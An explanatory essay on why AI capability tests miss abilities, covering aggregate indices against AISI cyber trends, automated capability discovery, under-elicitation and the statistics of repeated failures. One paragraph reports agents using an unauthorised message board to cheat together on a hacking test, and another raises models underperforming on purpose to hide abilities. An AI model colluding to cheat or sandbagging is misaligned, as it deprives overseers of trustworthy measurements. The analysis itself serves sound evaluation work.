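Even an ability that a battery tests can have little effect on the total score. In May 2026, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam and gave no figures. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that Mythos Preview far exceeded the trend on cyber tasks.

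AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI calculates time horizons much as METR does, but for an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

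| | Epoch Capabilities Index | AISI's cyber time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Many benchmarks | Finding and exploiting security weaknesses |
| Unit | Index points, estimated from benchmark scores | Time the task takes a human expert, at 80% success |
| Mythos Preview | Near the trend, by Marcus's reading | Far above the trend |

Neither Marcus nor AISI makes this comparison, and a doubling in the length of cyber tasks can't be converted into index points. The size of the jump is also uncertain. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the test was close to its ceiling. AISI says it isn't clear whether the two models are the start of a faster trend.

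Both results could easily be right, though. Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 tests, and a new model normally gains 5 points on each. If the model gains 45 points on one test and 5 on each of the others, the index rises by 7 points instead of 5. Someone who saw only the index might think the model had improved slightly more than usual. They would miss the 45-point gain, which someone defending a computer network would want to know about.

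In response to alarm over METR's graph of time horizons, Marcus objected that the graph requires only 50% success, covers only software tasks, and doesn't show that Mythos Preview is an important step towards broad superintelligence. AISI's result partly answers the first objection, because it uses an 80% standard, but doesn't contradict the other two. Marcus also expects the model's techniques to work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A large jump in cyber ability would be consistent with that. It would therefore be sensible for testers to publish the trend for each field along with the overall index, and to investigate any field that departs sharply from its trend.

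Testing systems one at a time can also miss what they do as a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test.

### Searching for new abilities

Testers can search for abilities and add them to a list as they find them, instead of trying to write a complete list in advance. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one AI model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles.

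The scientist begins with a small archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it looks at a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, writing the instructions and the scoring rule as code. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. A program marks the answers to tasks that have a single correct answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the rest. The system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

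Lu and colleagues ran this for 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. It produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each, in 25 broad groups that included puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but didn't replace "dog". It also solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online.

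They then asked people to check the tasks and the marking. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks agreed fairly well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86. This score combines precision (the share of answers marked correct that people also considered correct) with recall (the share of answers people considered correct that were marked correct). If P is precision and R is recall,

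F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.90 would give about 0.86. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and it agreed less well with people on the tasks they considered very difficult.

One published success illustrates the problem. GPT-4o was given the front, side and top views of a solid object and had to describe the object. Read literally, the front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total of 7, but the side view is only 5 units high. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high, gave the total height as 5, and didn't mention any inconsistency. Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A stricter judge might have marked the answer wrong or discarded the question as inconsistent.

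The search was also far from complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of new proposals still counted as interestingly new, not much lower than the average of 27% over the whole run. The search could therefore have found many more tasks, though some might have been minor variations on existing skills. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which makes the results more stable, but every run could also have missed the same kinds of tasks.

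None of the examples described here is an ability that people lack. The scientist model was trained on human text and selects the tasks it rates as interesting, so it will probably invent the kinds of tasks people write about. All the tasks also had to be in a form that a text model could set and attempt. An automatic search like this is good for finding unexpected strengths and weaknesses in familiar kinds of work, but there is much weaker evidence that it can find an unfamiliar ability. The models in the experiment are old, and a more capable scientist model might do better.

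Human experts can also explore a system without a checklist. Lu and colleagues note that people usually get to know a new model by trial and error. Users discovered that models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" and deciding whether 0.9 or 0.11 was bigger. To search more deliberately, a tester could give a locksmith, a field biologist and a poker player a week each with the system and ask them to record anything that surprised them. Their different backgrounds should lead them to try different things, and they can follow up odd results immediately.

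But a surprising success may be luck. An expert who tries 200 tasks, each with a 1% chance of a fluke, should expect two flukes. To confirm an ability, the tester should write new items of the same kind and give them to the system under controlled conditions. Experts are also less likely to notice an ability if they can't follow or check its results. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to become harder as AI systems become more capable, especially if they start doing AI research that people don't fully understand.

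### Abilities that don't show

A battery can include a good test of an ability and still give a false negative if testers do too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out an ability that a system has. Barnett and Thiergart give a 2024 example involving buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker write data into the wrong part of a computer's memory. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

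More recent models also show large gains, as in GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. In AISI's cyber tests, each model could use at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, and models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons.

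AISI has also tested models on simulated attacks against whole computer networks, with up to 100 million tokens, or 40 times the usual limit. It thinks the models would probably have done better with even more tokens. Recent models benefit the most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI keeps the limit so that results can be compared over time. A tester who wants to know the most a system can do needs a different test, with as many tokens and useful tools as possible.

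A model can also fail a task before it reaches the part that tests the ability in question. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had failed a simulated attack on the kind of control systems used in power plants and factories. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model couldn't attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached them. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

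Suppose a task has five stages, and a system has a 60% chance of getting through each of the first four. It will reach the fifth stage in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). In ten attempts, it has a 25% chance of never getting there, in which case the test gives no information about the skill needed for the fifth stage. The tester should therefore also start some attempts at that stage.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. A system that breaks into a computer in a test can do at least that, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best ones. The system that failed might also have most of the skills it needs and be able to pick up the rest from information in its prompt.

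Barnett and Thiergart's claim about lower bounds is a little too strong, because a success shows only that the system can complete that task under those conditions. They acknowledge that real problems don't come from a standard set of questions.

The missing upper bound matters more for some dangers than for others. To judge whether criminals could misuse a system, testers only need to be better than the criminals at bringing out its abilities. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can match a government's resources. A system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. A system might also do badly on a test on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the system has a reason to hide what it can do.

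Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this won't work for superhuman abilities, because people can't provide examples of things they don't know how to do. But testers don't need examples if a program can check the results, such as by checking a proof or confirming that an attack succeeded. They can let the model make many attempts and reward the successful ones. This wouldn't help with abilities whose results nobody can grade, such as making good plans for the next century.

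Testers can still make limited claims about what a system can't do. For example, they might report that a model never exceeded 20% with a certain budget and set of tools, despite two months of work by a skilled team. If the score rose from 10% to 18% to 20% as they doubled the budget twice, they would have some reason to think it was levelling off. But GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from a different way of using the model, and testers would not have predicted it by extrapolating from scores under the old method.

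### What a run of failures rules out

If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an AI system fails a task in all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were 4.9%, the chance of this would be 0.951⁶⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. When all n attempts fail, this limit is approximately 3/n.

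If a system fails all 60 attempts, the tester can't conclude that its success rate is zero. A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 55% chance of failing all 60. With 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
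| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% |

Repeated failures can change a tester's beliefs only a little. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that a system can't do a task at all or that it succeeds 1% of the time. After 60 straight failures, the tester should still give the second possibility a probability of about 35%.

A success rate of 1% can be useful in practice if successes can be recognised. If each attempt costs $2 and a program can check the results, the user gets one success for about $200, which is cheap for finding a serious flaw in a bank's software. If nobody can tell the good answer from the 99 bad ones, the same success rate is close to useless.

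These calculations depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose only one prompt in 20 brings out an ability, but the system succeeds every time with the right prompt. A tester who picks one prompt at random and uses it 60 times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures, while one who picks 60 different prompts at random has less than a 5% chance of missing the ability (0.95⁶⁰). Both approaches take about the same effort, so it is better to vary the prompts and tools than to repeat one set-up.

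Even then, the upper limit applies only to the prompts and tools the tester chose from, so it doesn't cover a method that nobody has thought of yet. For an ability that isn't on the list, the tester has made no attempts, so the results are compatible with any success rate.
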